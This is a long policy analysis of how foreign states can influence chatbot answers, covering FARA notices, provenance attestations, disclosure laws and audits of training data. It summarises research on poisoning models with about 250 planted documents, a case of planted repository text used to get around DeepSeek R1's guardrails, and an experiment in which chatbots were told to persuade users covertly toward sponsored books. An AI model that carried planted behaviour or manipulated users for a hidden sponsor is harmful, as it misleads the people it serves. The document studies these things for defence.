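Anyone can look up Hanover's client in the FARA register, but investigators could not connect the Burke Institute to Russia without account records that only OpenAI held. OpenAI had those records because the operators used ChatGPT to write their posts. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. If the operators had written the posts themselves, or used a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate them.

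OpenAI found that most of the posts attracted few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI did not report that the operators were aiming at chatbots. But the site has much of what did well in Market Brew's tests, including academic articles, credentials and statistics, and it has no notice that a chatbot could pass on to users.

### Why the audits disagree

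Several groups have measured how often chatbots draw on state-backed sources in general. Their results seem to conflict because the groups asked the chatbots different questions and counted different things.

FDD found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of responses. The most common sources included Qatar's Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency, *China Daily* and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18 percent of responses. FDD's figure is higher partly because it counted outlets from many countries, while ISD counted only Russian ones. FDD also told the chatbots to cite sources every time, which gave each answer more opportunities to include a state-aligned source.

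ISD's results depended heavily on the questions it asked. Russian content appeared in just over 10 percent of answers to neutral questions, but in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. ISD's headline figure would have been little more than half as high if it had asked only neutral questions. An audit that uses loaded questions can show how a chatbot responds to biased prompts, but it exaggerates how often ordinary users see such content.

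NPR and NewsGuard reached a more reassuring result because they checked whether the chatbots' answers were right, not which pages they cited. The chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR also found that they failed less often than search engines, although the comparison is rough because the criteria differed. A chatbot failed if it repeated a falsehood or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

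Yet the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines did. Chatbot users are still less likely to see any disclosure notice on those sites, because they can read a claim without opening the page it came from, while search engine users have to open the page.

Chatbots scored worse in an earlier NewsGuard test. In March 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network as fact a third of the time, according to Lawfare. Chatbots may have improved since then, but the questions also differed, so the two scores do not establish a trend. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish fighter pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine. Because he never existed, a chatbot searching for his name would find mostly Russian sources, as with the village of Volnoye. Any chatbot will score worse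 on questions about invented people or events than on questions about well-covered ones.

Scores also vary between runs. Mistral's answers about Volnoye changed when the Global Disinformation Index repeated its question, so the results of an audit that asks each question once may be partly due to chance.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. When ChatGPT warned NPR that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, it gave the kind of warning a disclosure rule is meant to produce. If it had also linked to one of those outlets, an audit like FDD's could have counted the answer as propaganda. A chatbot might also repeat an accurate statistic from a Hanover report without mentioning Israel. That answer would pass an accuracy test, but the user would not know whose report it came from. Discussing FDD's findings, CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI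 normalizes foreign influence* concedes that chatbots' answers are often nuanced but objects that their citations steer users towards a narrow group of sources.

To judge disclosure, an audit would have to take the answers that rely on a state-sponsored page and count how many name the state. Drop Site came closest, but it asked five chatbots only one question about one website, Paxpoint.

### Passing the notice on

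A chatbot could repeat the notice whenever it uses a page that carries one. For example, it could add beside a claim from Paxpoint that Clock Tower X distributes the site on behalf of the State of Israel. Because the chatbot would only be repeating what the publisher had declared, the provider would not have to decide what counts as propaganda, or whether Al Jazeera belongs in the same category as Pravda.

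The simplest method is to look for the notice on the page. Clock Tower X and Piro both end their notices with the same sentence, "Additional information is available at the Department of Justice, Washington, DC." A provider could search each page for that wording before its software discards the footer, and store the notice with the page's address. The main danger is that journalists also quote these notices, so a program that looked only for the wording might wrongly attribute an investigation of Clock Tower X to Clock Tower X itself.

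Checking against the FARA register would prevent that mistake and also find sites that put the notice only on their home page. But the register is awkward to use for this. For Clock Tower X, the U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 filings of informational materials between 29 May and 2 August 2026. Each entry gives the date, the type of filing, the foreign principal and a link to a document, but the website's address appears only inside the document.

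A provider would therefore have to download the documents and extract the addresses carefully. Clock Tower X's filed article about Iranian missile parts comes from allyvia.org, but its footnotes link to the US Treasury, the State Department and the *Wall Street Journal*. A program that collected every address in the file would mark all three as Israeli agents. It would have to take only the page's own address, which is printed on every sheet of this filing. In another filing, from the firm's site Cognitura, overlapping text has garbled one copy of the notice so badly that a program could not match it.

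Filings can also reach the register late. The copy of the Allyvia article has a printing date of 30 April, but the department stamped it as received on 2 June, although the law allows only 48 hours. The firm may have filed the article earlier. Such a delay would matter little for a website that a provider had already identified, but for a new site it could mean a month of chatbot answers without a notice.

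The Department of Justice could remove most of these difficulties if it asked registrants to enter their web addresses in a separate field and published the list. Registrants already give the department copies of their pages, so this would add very little work. Hanover could also put its notice in the llms.txt file it provides for language models.

Some cases would still need judgement. Salem Media's websites publish plenty of material unrelated to Israel, so a provider could not fairly label the whole company because Clock Tower X had promised Havas to place messages there. It would have to label individual articles, which it could do only if Salem marked them. If a website with no ties to Hanover copied one of its reports without the footer, neither method would catch the copy unless the provider also compared the text. And if a model learned a page's content during training, the provider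 would have no retrieved page to attach the notice to.

The notice should also appear next to the claim that depends on the sponsored page. Nassetta and Gross found that a label on an RT video changed viewers' beliefs only when it was too prominent to miss, so a notice that appears when someone hovers over a footnote would probably achieve little. If the chatbot reads a sponsored page but does not cite it, the provider still has a record that its software fetched the page and could list the page among its sources.

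The remedy would do nothing about the Burke Institute, which has no notice to repeat. It might help such a site, because users who got used to seeing notices could take the absence of one as a sign of independence. At present, a firm like Clock Tower X can comply with FARA and still reach chatbot users who never see its notice. If every chatbot displayed such notices, some firms would have more reason not to register, particularly while prosecutors are bringing few criminal cases against unregistered agents.

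## 2024–2026: Provenance attestations and what a model provider could be made to declare

A chatbot can pass on a sponsor's notice only when it has fetched a page that carries one. If the influence came through training, a system prompt or the developer's owner, there is no such page, and users depend on the companies that built the model to disclose the influence. A provenance attestation would make those companies sign a statement of where the model, its data and its funding came from, with a penalty if the statement is false. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a complete attestation, but both already require parts of one.

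### What an attestation could cover

The FCC's certifications for leased airtime concern one programme and one lessee. A model has many more suppliers, so its provider would have more to declare:

- **Ownership and state funding.** Which governments, or bodies they control, own part of the provider, lend to it or give it grants.
- **Legal duties about content.** Whether any government's law dictates what the model may say, as China's does, and whether the version offered abroad follows that law.
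- **Paid data and placement.** Whether anyone gave the provider money, free data or anything else of value to get material into its training or its answers.
- **Fine-tuning contractors.** Who wrote or rated the example answers, and whether they took outside money for it.
- **System-prompt instructions.** Any standing instruction about a government or a disputed event that someone outside the company requested.
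- **The base model.** Whose model the provider started from, and which version.

A user can look at ownership, legal duties and the base model to see who was in a position to influence a model's answers. A payment or an instruction is evidence that someone tried to influence them.

Some providers already make public promises about paid placement. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared the official statements of several companies as of May 2026. OpenAI states that it labels ads in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answer, and does not let them influence it. Anthropic states that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of any system that sells space inside the generated text. But these promises concern advertisers, and a ministry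 that offered a provider a free news archive, or asked it to use a certain place name, would not be buying an ad.

Paid material can also affect models after the sponsorship deal ends. Wu and Bao (2025) point out in *Advertising in AI systems* that companies train their models on people's reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained sponsored text, the next model may keep the bias after everyone has lost track of the sponsorship. A declaration about paid placement would therefore have to cover old chat logs as well as new data.

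### What hashes and signatures prove

A data vendor that signs a declaration about a dataset of millions of documents has to show which version the declaration covers, and it can do this with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash as the first. The vendor computes the hash of its dataset, attaches its declaration and signs both with a private key that only it holds. The buyer checks the signature with the vendor's public key, then hashes its own copy of the data and compares the result with the signed hash.

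A vendor can also prove that one document belongs to a dataset without revealing the rest. It hashes every document separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a document is included, it hands over the document and one neighbouring hash for each round of pairing. A dataset of *n* documents requires log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so 28 would be enough for the 189 million Chinese documents in which Waight and colleagues looked for government scripts.

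A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this declaration about this data, and that nobody has changed either since. It does not prove that the declaration is honest. A vendor can leave the sponsor line blank and the signature will still be valid. The declaration may also be incomplete, because a vendor can sign for one file and privately send the contractor another.

A provider can publish the hashes of a dataset and a model, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the provider trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Each version of the system prompt needs its own hash.

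Even a complete and honest provenance record can fail to reveal tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and how that text let users get around the model's safety guardrails. DeepSeek could have signed an accurate list of those repositories without knowing about the planted text.

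Signed records are still worth having because they are hard to rewrite. Reporters uncovered the CIA's conduits by comparing forms that the foundations had filed years earlier. If a provider has to sign its declarations when it trains a model, it cannot quietly replace them after a journalist asks questions, and a false declaration becomes evidence against it.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and the largest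 websites from which the provider collected text. A reader might find a state news agency's website in that list, but the list wouldn't show which other sites repeat official wording.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and a federal judge refused in March 2026. As of 28 November the appeals court had not ruled, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

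Both laws grew largely out of worries about copyright and privacy, so they deal with what a developer pays for data, not with sponsorship. A government that wants its account of events in a model would pay the developer, who could fill in both summaries completely without mentioning that payment.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This exception is close to a disclosure rule because it permits a slant that the user knows about.

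OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. They must request four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. None of these has to mention a sponsor. But agencies may request more, including the system prompt, the country where any foreign training took place, any changes a reseller made to the model, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations.

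The request about foreign regulation is probably the best one in any of these rules, because a Chinese developer that answered honestly would have to describe how it had applied China's content law. But agencies do not have to make the request, the public does not see the reply, and the memorandum does not cover payments or ownership. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

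The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has gone further on ownership. Its first draft of a contract clause, in March 2026, would have allowed only American AI. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, it would also have banned components that non-American companies had made or controlled. After industry objected, the agency issued a June draft that told contractors to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the agency also asked for comments on the risk that a foreign owner might covertly change a model while the contractor's name stayed the same.

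GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors must demonstrate compliance, partly through attestations from their subcontractors, and must report a material violation within 72 hours. Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that they also have seven days to report any major change that makes the model's answers more biased or less truthful. This chain of declarations ends with a government contracting officer rather than the public.

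Bills in Congress divide in a similar way. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in 2025, would require officials to publish a list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and keep most of them out of federal agencies. Ordinary users could consult this list, so it is the closest thing to a label. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on disclosing training data. State chatbot laws, by contrast, mostly require companies to tell customers they are talking to a machine, as DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains.

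| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sees the answers | Does it cover sponsorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | In force | Public | No |
| California's AB 2013 | In force; appeal pending | Public | No |
| OMB memorandum | In force until December 2027 | Federal agencies | Foreign regulation only, and only if an agency asks |
| GSA contract clause | In force since October | Contracting officers | Ownership and foreign control, but not payments |
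| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Public, through a list | Country of origin only |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill | Depends on FTC rules | No |
| State chatbot laws | Several in force | Users | No |

### A declaration passed up the chain

Suppose a provider called Alder wants its chatbot to answer questions about world affairs better. It hires a contractor, Brightwell, to supply 20,000 example answers for fine-tuning, and Brightwell buys 5,000 of them from a data vendor, Castor. A foreign ministry has paid Castor $200,000 to slant 300 of these. They use the ministry's names for places in a disputed border region and leave out a court ruling that went against it. Section 507 makes the people who handle a broadcast tell the next company about any payment. Under a similar rule for models, the following would happen:

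1. Castor declares the payment, names the ministry, identifies the 300 answers, and signs the declaration together with the hash of the dataset.
2. Brightwell checks that its copy matches the hash. It forwards Castor's declaration with one of its own, stating whether it or its workers took outside money.
3. Alder collects both declarations before it trains the model. It can delete the 300 answers, or keep them and report the ministry's payment in its public attestation.
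4. If Alder keeps them, a user who asks about the border region sees a notice that the ministry paid for some of the training examples on that subject.

Alder would almost certainly delete the answers, because few companies would want to show that notice. The chain's main benefit would be to give Alder the choice.

If Alder did keep them, it could not easily say how much they had changed a given answer. Qiu and Mei define this sort of influence as a difference between two probabilities:

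influence = P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

Here *x* is what the sponsor wants to promote, *u* is the user's preferences and *c* is the conversation. do(π) means the sponsor intervened, and do(∅) means nobody did. To estimate the second probability, Alder would have to train another copy of the model without the 300 answers. A rule triggered by the payment avoids this expense, just as section 317 never required proof that payola had changed a disc jockey's taste.

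If Castor does not disclose the payment, the hashes still match, Brightwell and Alder sign statements they believe to be true, and the user sees no notice. Radio listeners likewise hear no notice when a record promoter does not disclose a payment.

The attestation chain works much better for some of the four routes by which a state can influence a model than for others. It works best when a supplier knows about a payment, as Castor did. When a state controls the developer, an honest attestation would name the owner and the content law. But the state might forbid the developer to mention a secret order, and if the company had no staff or assets in the United States, American officials could do little beyond barring it from the US market.

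With paid publishing, Alder could truthfully declare that no government had paid it, even while its chatbot quoted the Hanover Institute, because Piro is outside the chain. Abundant state media has no sponsor to declare, but a fuller version of the European summary could show how much of it the provider had collected.

An employee who tampers in secret defeats the chain in the same way as Castor's silence. Individual signatures would help afterwards by showing who approved each change to the data. They would also turn the employee's silence into a false statement, which may be easier to prosecute than a failure to register.

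### Building on another company's open weights

Many companies download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the finished model but not the training data or code, and fine-tune it. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a news assistant from a Chinese open-weight model. As with DeepSeek, any slant in the model itself is included in the download. The company can vouch for its own fine-tuning data and system prompt, but it knows no more than its users do about what the original developer put into pretraining or which instructions officials gave.

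The Ohio company also has no contract that lets it demand answers. It is like a station two steps away from a programme's source, except that the source is abroad and gave the programme to everyone.

California counts a company as a developer if it fine-tunes a model enough to change its performance materially, but such a company can summarise only the data it knows about. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that training the original took. Most fine-tuning takes far less, so most such companies publish nothing.

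The GSA's clause is the strictest. Contractors must pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of open-weight models, but not to developers of "fully open" models, who have published their data and code as well. Commenting on the June draft, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reported. That is sensible for protecting government files, which a model's author never sees if the contractor runs the model itself, but it does not work for sponsorship, because users need to know who made the model.

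The exception for fully open models makes sense because outsiders can inspect everything, but they might find a suspicious set of articles without learning who paid for it.

A workable attestation would let the Ohio company answer "unknown", provided it named the base model and gave the hash of the version it downloaded. Users could then look up the original developer and any tests others had run on that version. The company would have to supply these details itself because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the finished product's new hash cannot be used to trace its origin. If many companies answered "unknown", large customers might start to prefer base models whose developers had signed an attestation.

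### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. xAI's case against California has become the main test of how much such laws can require AI companies to disclose. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court might apply.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. A state can compel a disclosure in commercial speech if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. The middle standard, from *Central Hudson*, also requires that the law be no more extensive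 than necessary. The strictest standard is the default when a law dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* standard harder to use. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to make certain disclosures about their services. The Supreme Court struck the law down and refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since interpreted controversy very broadly. Some have blocked cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

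In xAI's case, Judge Jesus Bernal decided that a training-data summary is probably commercial speech because it helps people compare products. California likewise argued on appeal that the summary is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). But Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the case was very different from *Zauderer*, which involved a misleading advertisement, and he warned that xAI might still win. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was really aimed at bias, because nothing in it required developers to discuss bias.

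An attestation about sponsorship could state facts or make political judgements. "The foreign ministry paid us $200,000" is a fact that the company already knows and that bears on whether a customer can rely on the product. A law that required a company to declare "Our model repeats Chinese propaganda" would probably fail, because that is a judgement on a heated political question. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require only facts, tie them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For an attestation, that would mean requiring names, amounts and instructions and leaving out terms such as "propaganda" or "hostile".

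Factual statements can also be controversial. A company might argue that the bare statement "subject to Chinese content law" implies an accusation, much as Keene objected to "political propaganda". A November 2026 Ninth Circuit decision on climate reporting offers limited guidance. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. This suggests that a law limited to what a company knows about itself would fare better than one that required a provider to assess risks further down its supply chain.

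### Trade secrets, false declarations and foreign investors

Providers guard their training data closely. xAI argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). Judge Bernal found that the company had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The trade-secret objection has some force against a law that requires detail about how a company selects and mixes its data. It is weaker against a sponsorship rule, because knowing the name of a sponsoring ministry would not help a competitor build a better model. A provider could report payments in broad ranges, as California already allows for the size of datasets, and publish only a hash of the data.

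The objection that dishonest people will lie is harder to answer. RT's employees allegedly invented a banker to fool Tenet's commentators, and a sponsor willing to do that would readily lie on a form. An attestation still forces honest companies to ask questions they might prefer to avoid and, like the FCC's certifications, removes the excuse that nobody asked. To catch a lie, an outsider would have to check the declaration against the data.

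A declaration can also harm companies that have done nothing wrong. Gulf state investment funds have invested in several leading American AI companies, and no law forbids it. A notice beside every answer saying that a foreign government owns part of the provider would suggest an influence that may not exist. The poll in Keene's case gives some reason to expect that voters, at least, would hold it against the company. Georgia's 2024 law shows how a government can exploit such suspicion when foreign money alone triggers the rule.

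One way to limit the damage is to separate the public record of ownership from the notice in the chatbot. A register that journalists and customers can search could list owners above a minimum stake. Only a payment or instruction to change the model's answers would require a notice. This would protect passive investors, but an owner could still exert influence without giving an instruction, for example by choosing the managers, much as the CIA chose sympathetic editors for *Encounter*.

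### Sponsored recommendations and the word "Sponsored"

This effort assumes that a notice helps the person who reads it. The best evidence about notices inside a chatbot concerns products rather than politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown and marked them as sponsored.

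Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. In one group, the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first. In three others, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose those books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
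|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias score zero. About 20 percent of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference to how often participants chose one, but instructing the model to persuade led to nearly three times the rate seen with the search page. The instruction required no retraining, which is a good reason to include system prompts in an attestation.

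The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the label and warning may still have had an effect. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the labelled group took part in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point drop would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

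Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. The chatbot argued just as hard with the label as without it, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The techniques most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book does not reveal either. State narratives often work by omission too, as in the Hanover Institute's report on racial bias, so a notice explaining what the sponsor asked for might be more useful than one that only names the sponsor.

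The last stage of the experiments provides some support for this. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers had fully explained the set-up and identified the sponsored books. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout, but most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

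Someone choosing a novel has little at stake and often no firm preference, whereas many people who ask about Gaza or Taiwan already hold strong views. Salvi and colleagues also tested only a single session, and their label named no sponsor. Nassetta and Gross found that a prominent label naming the Russian government reduced the effect of an RT video. A notice that a foreign ministry had paid for part of an answer might therefore work better than the word "Sponsored" did for books, though it might also lead people to reject an accurate answer.

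## 2024–2026: Auditing training and fine-tuning data for a hidden sponsor

If Castor, the data vendor in the earlier example, hid the foreign ministry's payment, the signed declarations would not reveal the 300 slanted answers. A data audit might still catch them. In a data audit, someone who did not help assemble the training or fine-tuning data inspects it and its paperwork.

### What an auditor would check, and in what order

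It makes sense to start with the cheapest records and use them to decide which text to read.

An audit starts with the source list, which should name every website, public dataset and vendor that supplied text. An auditor can compare the web addresses with a list of state outlets, such as the 1,183 addresses from 173 countries that Li and colleagues compiled for their WorldStateMedia collection. The auditor can also check the FARA register for firms that publish for foreign governments. A match shows the auditor where to look but does not prove sponsorship, because the provider may have collected a state newspaper like any other website.

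The auditor next examines contracts and payments to learn who chose the material, what the vendor charged and whether anyone else paid for it. A vendor that sells far below cost may have another source of income, much as the German steamship lines' flat monthly payments looked like a subsidy. But Alder's accounts would show only what it paid Brightwell, and Brightwell's only what it paid Castor. To find the ministry's money, the auditor would need Castor's bank records, which Castor would probably hand over only if a contract or a subpoena required it.

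The auditor then reads samples of the text with specific questions in mind, because a general impression of bias would be hard to defend. Li and colleagues tried this on English-language articles about Crimea from Russian and Ukrainian state media. They wrote 19 yes-or-no questions, and a program chose the ones that best separated the two countries' coverage. For 94 percent of the articles, it chose whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian ones that Russia had "annexed" it. An auditor could check the place names in Castor's answers in the same way. The missing court ruling would be harder to spot, because a reader would have to know about it already.

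The fourth step is to search for overlap with known state text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese government scripts. WorldStateMedia can supply the reference text for 136 countries, but it has little from countries such as India, whose state media are mainly radio and television, and its English articles stop in mid-2025. The FARA register is a second source, because agents must file copies of what they distribute. Neither would contain answers a ministry had commissioned from Castor, so finding no overlap shows only that nobody copied the known material.

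The auditor reviews records of changes last, because a large dataset may have millions of them and the earlier steps show which ones matter. A signed dataset record shows that a file has changed, and a change log also shows who changed it, when, and who approved the change. If one employee added 300 answers the night before training and nobody approved them, the auditor should ask why, even if the answers look unremarkable.

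### Why fine-tuning data is easier to audit

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind several models, including OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data. OLMo 3's main pretraining set is 4.05 terabytes, too large for the researchers to process in full, so they drew a random sample of 500,000 documents. The two fine-tuning sets they studied are 3 gigabytes and 810 megabytes, and they processed all of the smaller one.

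Fine-tuning data also comes from employees, contractors and vendors, whose contracts an auditor can read, whereas most people whose web pages end up in pretraining data have never dealt with the provider. Yet Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less carefully than pretraining data. Companies know that outsiders tamper with public web pages, but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

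Some simple arithmetic shows how much the size of a dataset matters. If a share *f* of the items is planted, a randomly chosen item is harmless with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that a sample of *n* items includes at least one planted item is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 3 percent of the items are planted, a random sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. When the planted fraction *f* is small, a sample of about 3/*f* items gives the same chance.

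| Data | Planted items | Share planted | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castor's 5,000 answers | 300 | 6% | About 50 |
| Brightwell's full set of 20,000 | 300 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| A billion web documents | 250 | 0.000025% | About 12 million |

An auditor who samples each supplier separately needs only a quarter as many answers from Castor as from the mixed set, so it makes sense to read the source list first. One person reading a document a minute would need about a century of full-time work to get through 12 million documents.

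In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model or its dataset. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The behaviour was much simpler than favouring a government, but an auditor cannot assume that a tiny share of planted text is harmless.

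The table's sample sizes also apply only if the auditor recognises every planted item in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of them, *f* in the formula becomes *r* times *f*. Ceron and colleagues used language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On a set of news articles already labelled by people, the models correctly labelled 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. An auditor who recognised 59 percent of planted items would need a sample of about 170 instead of 100 when *f* is 3 percent. The sample might need to be larger still if a sponsor disguised the politics of its items, which was not done in those news articles.

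### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built the open-weight model TildeOpen to work well in 34 European languages, including Latvian, Ukrainian and Russian. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they removed Russian state propaganda from the model's pretraining data. They believe they were the first to do this when training a language model. They checked their own data, so this was not strictly an audit, but an outside auditor could use the same methods.

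The developers first removed pages in every language from blacklisted websites, including Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. They describe this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

In the remaining data, they still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in Russian. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tended to occur together, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

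Russian law makes text about the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights one-sided. People who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison, and another law restricts what people can say about LGBT rights. A model trained on the remaining text could reproduce the result of censorship as if it were public agreement. An auditor who looked only for payments would miss this problem.

A topic filter cannot distinguish documents by who wrote them. It could easily delete both a Kremlin statement about the war and a report by the independent site Meduza, because they would share many keywords. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums. They have not tested TildeOpen for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for many of its languages. So we don't know whether the filter made the model's answers less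 favourable to the Russian government, or what else it changed.

The developers applied the topic filter only to Russian, arguing that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. This is debatable for some of those languages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 7 percent of the Latin-script Serbian pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, which TildeOpen's developers also used, compared with 1 percent of the Russian pages. Almost all of the Serbian state media pages came from controlled outlets. This does not show that Serbian text is more slanted, since Russian law also restrains private publishers, but it is a good reason to run the same check on every language.

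### China's sampling standard

China has the most detailed official procedure for checking training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, describes how providers should check their data and their models' answers. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use it.

It includes several steps that an auditor looking for a sponsor would take. A provider must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It needs a contract for any data it buys, and cannot use the data if the seller will not vouch for its source, quality and safety. Evaluators inspect at least 10 percent of the purchase records. For data the provider collected itself, they check at least 1,000 items for a record of when and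 where it found them. The people who label fine-tuning data cannot review their own work.

The standard then sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

| What evaluators check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
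| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

These checks measure the general level of prohibited content and are much less suited to finding rare items. A dataset can pass the manual check with 160 unacceptable items in the sample of 4,000, or 4 percent. Brightwell's set would pass even if the evaluators recognised all 300 of Castor's slanted answers, because they make up only 1.5 percent of it. If someone had planted 250 documents among a billion, a sample of 4,000 would have about one chance in a thousand of including any. The 10 percent sample would include about 25 on average, but that helps only if the software recognises them.

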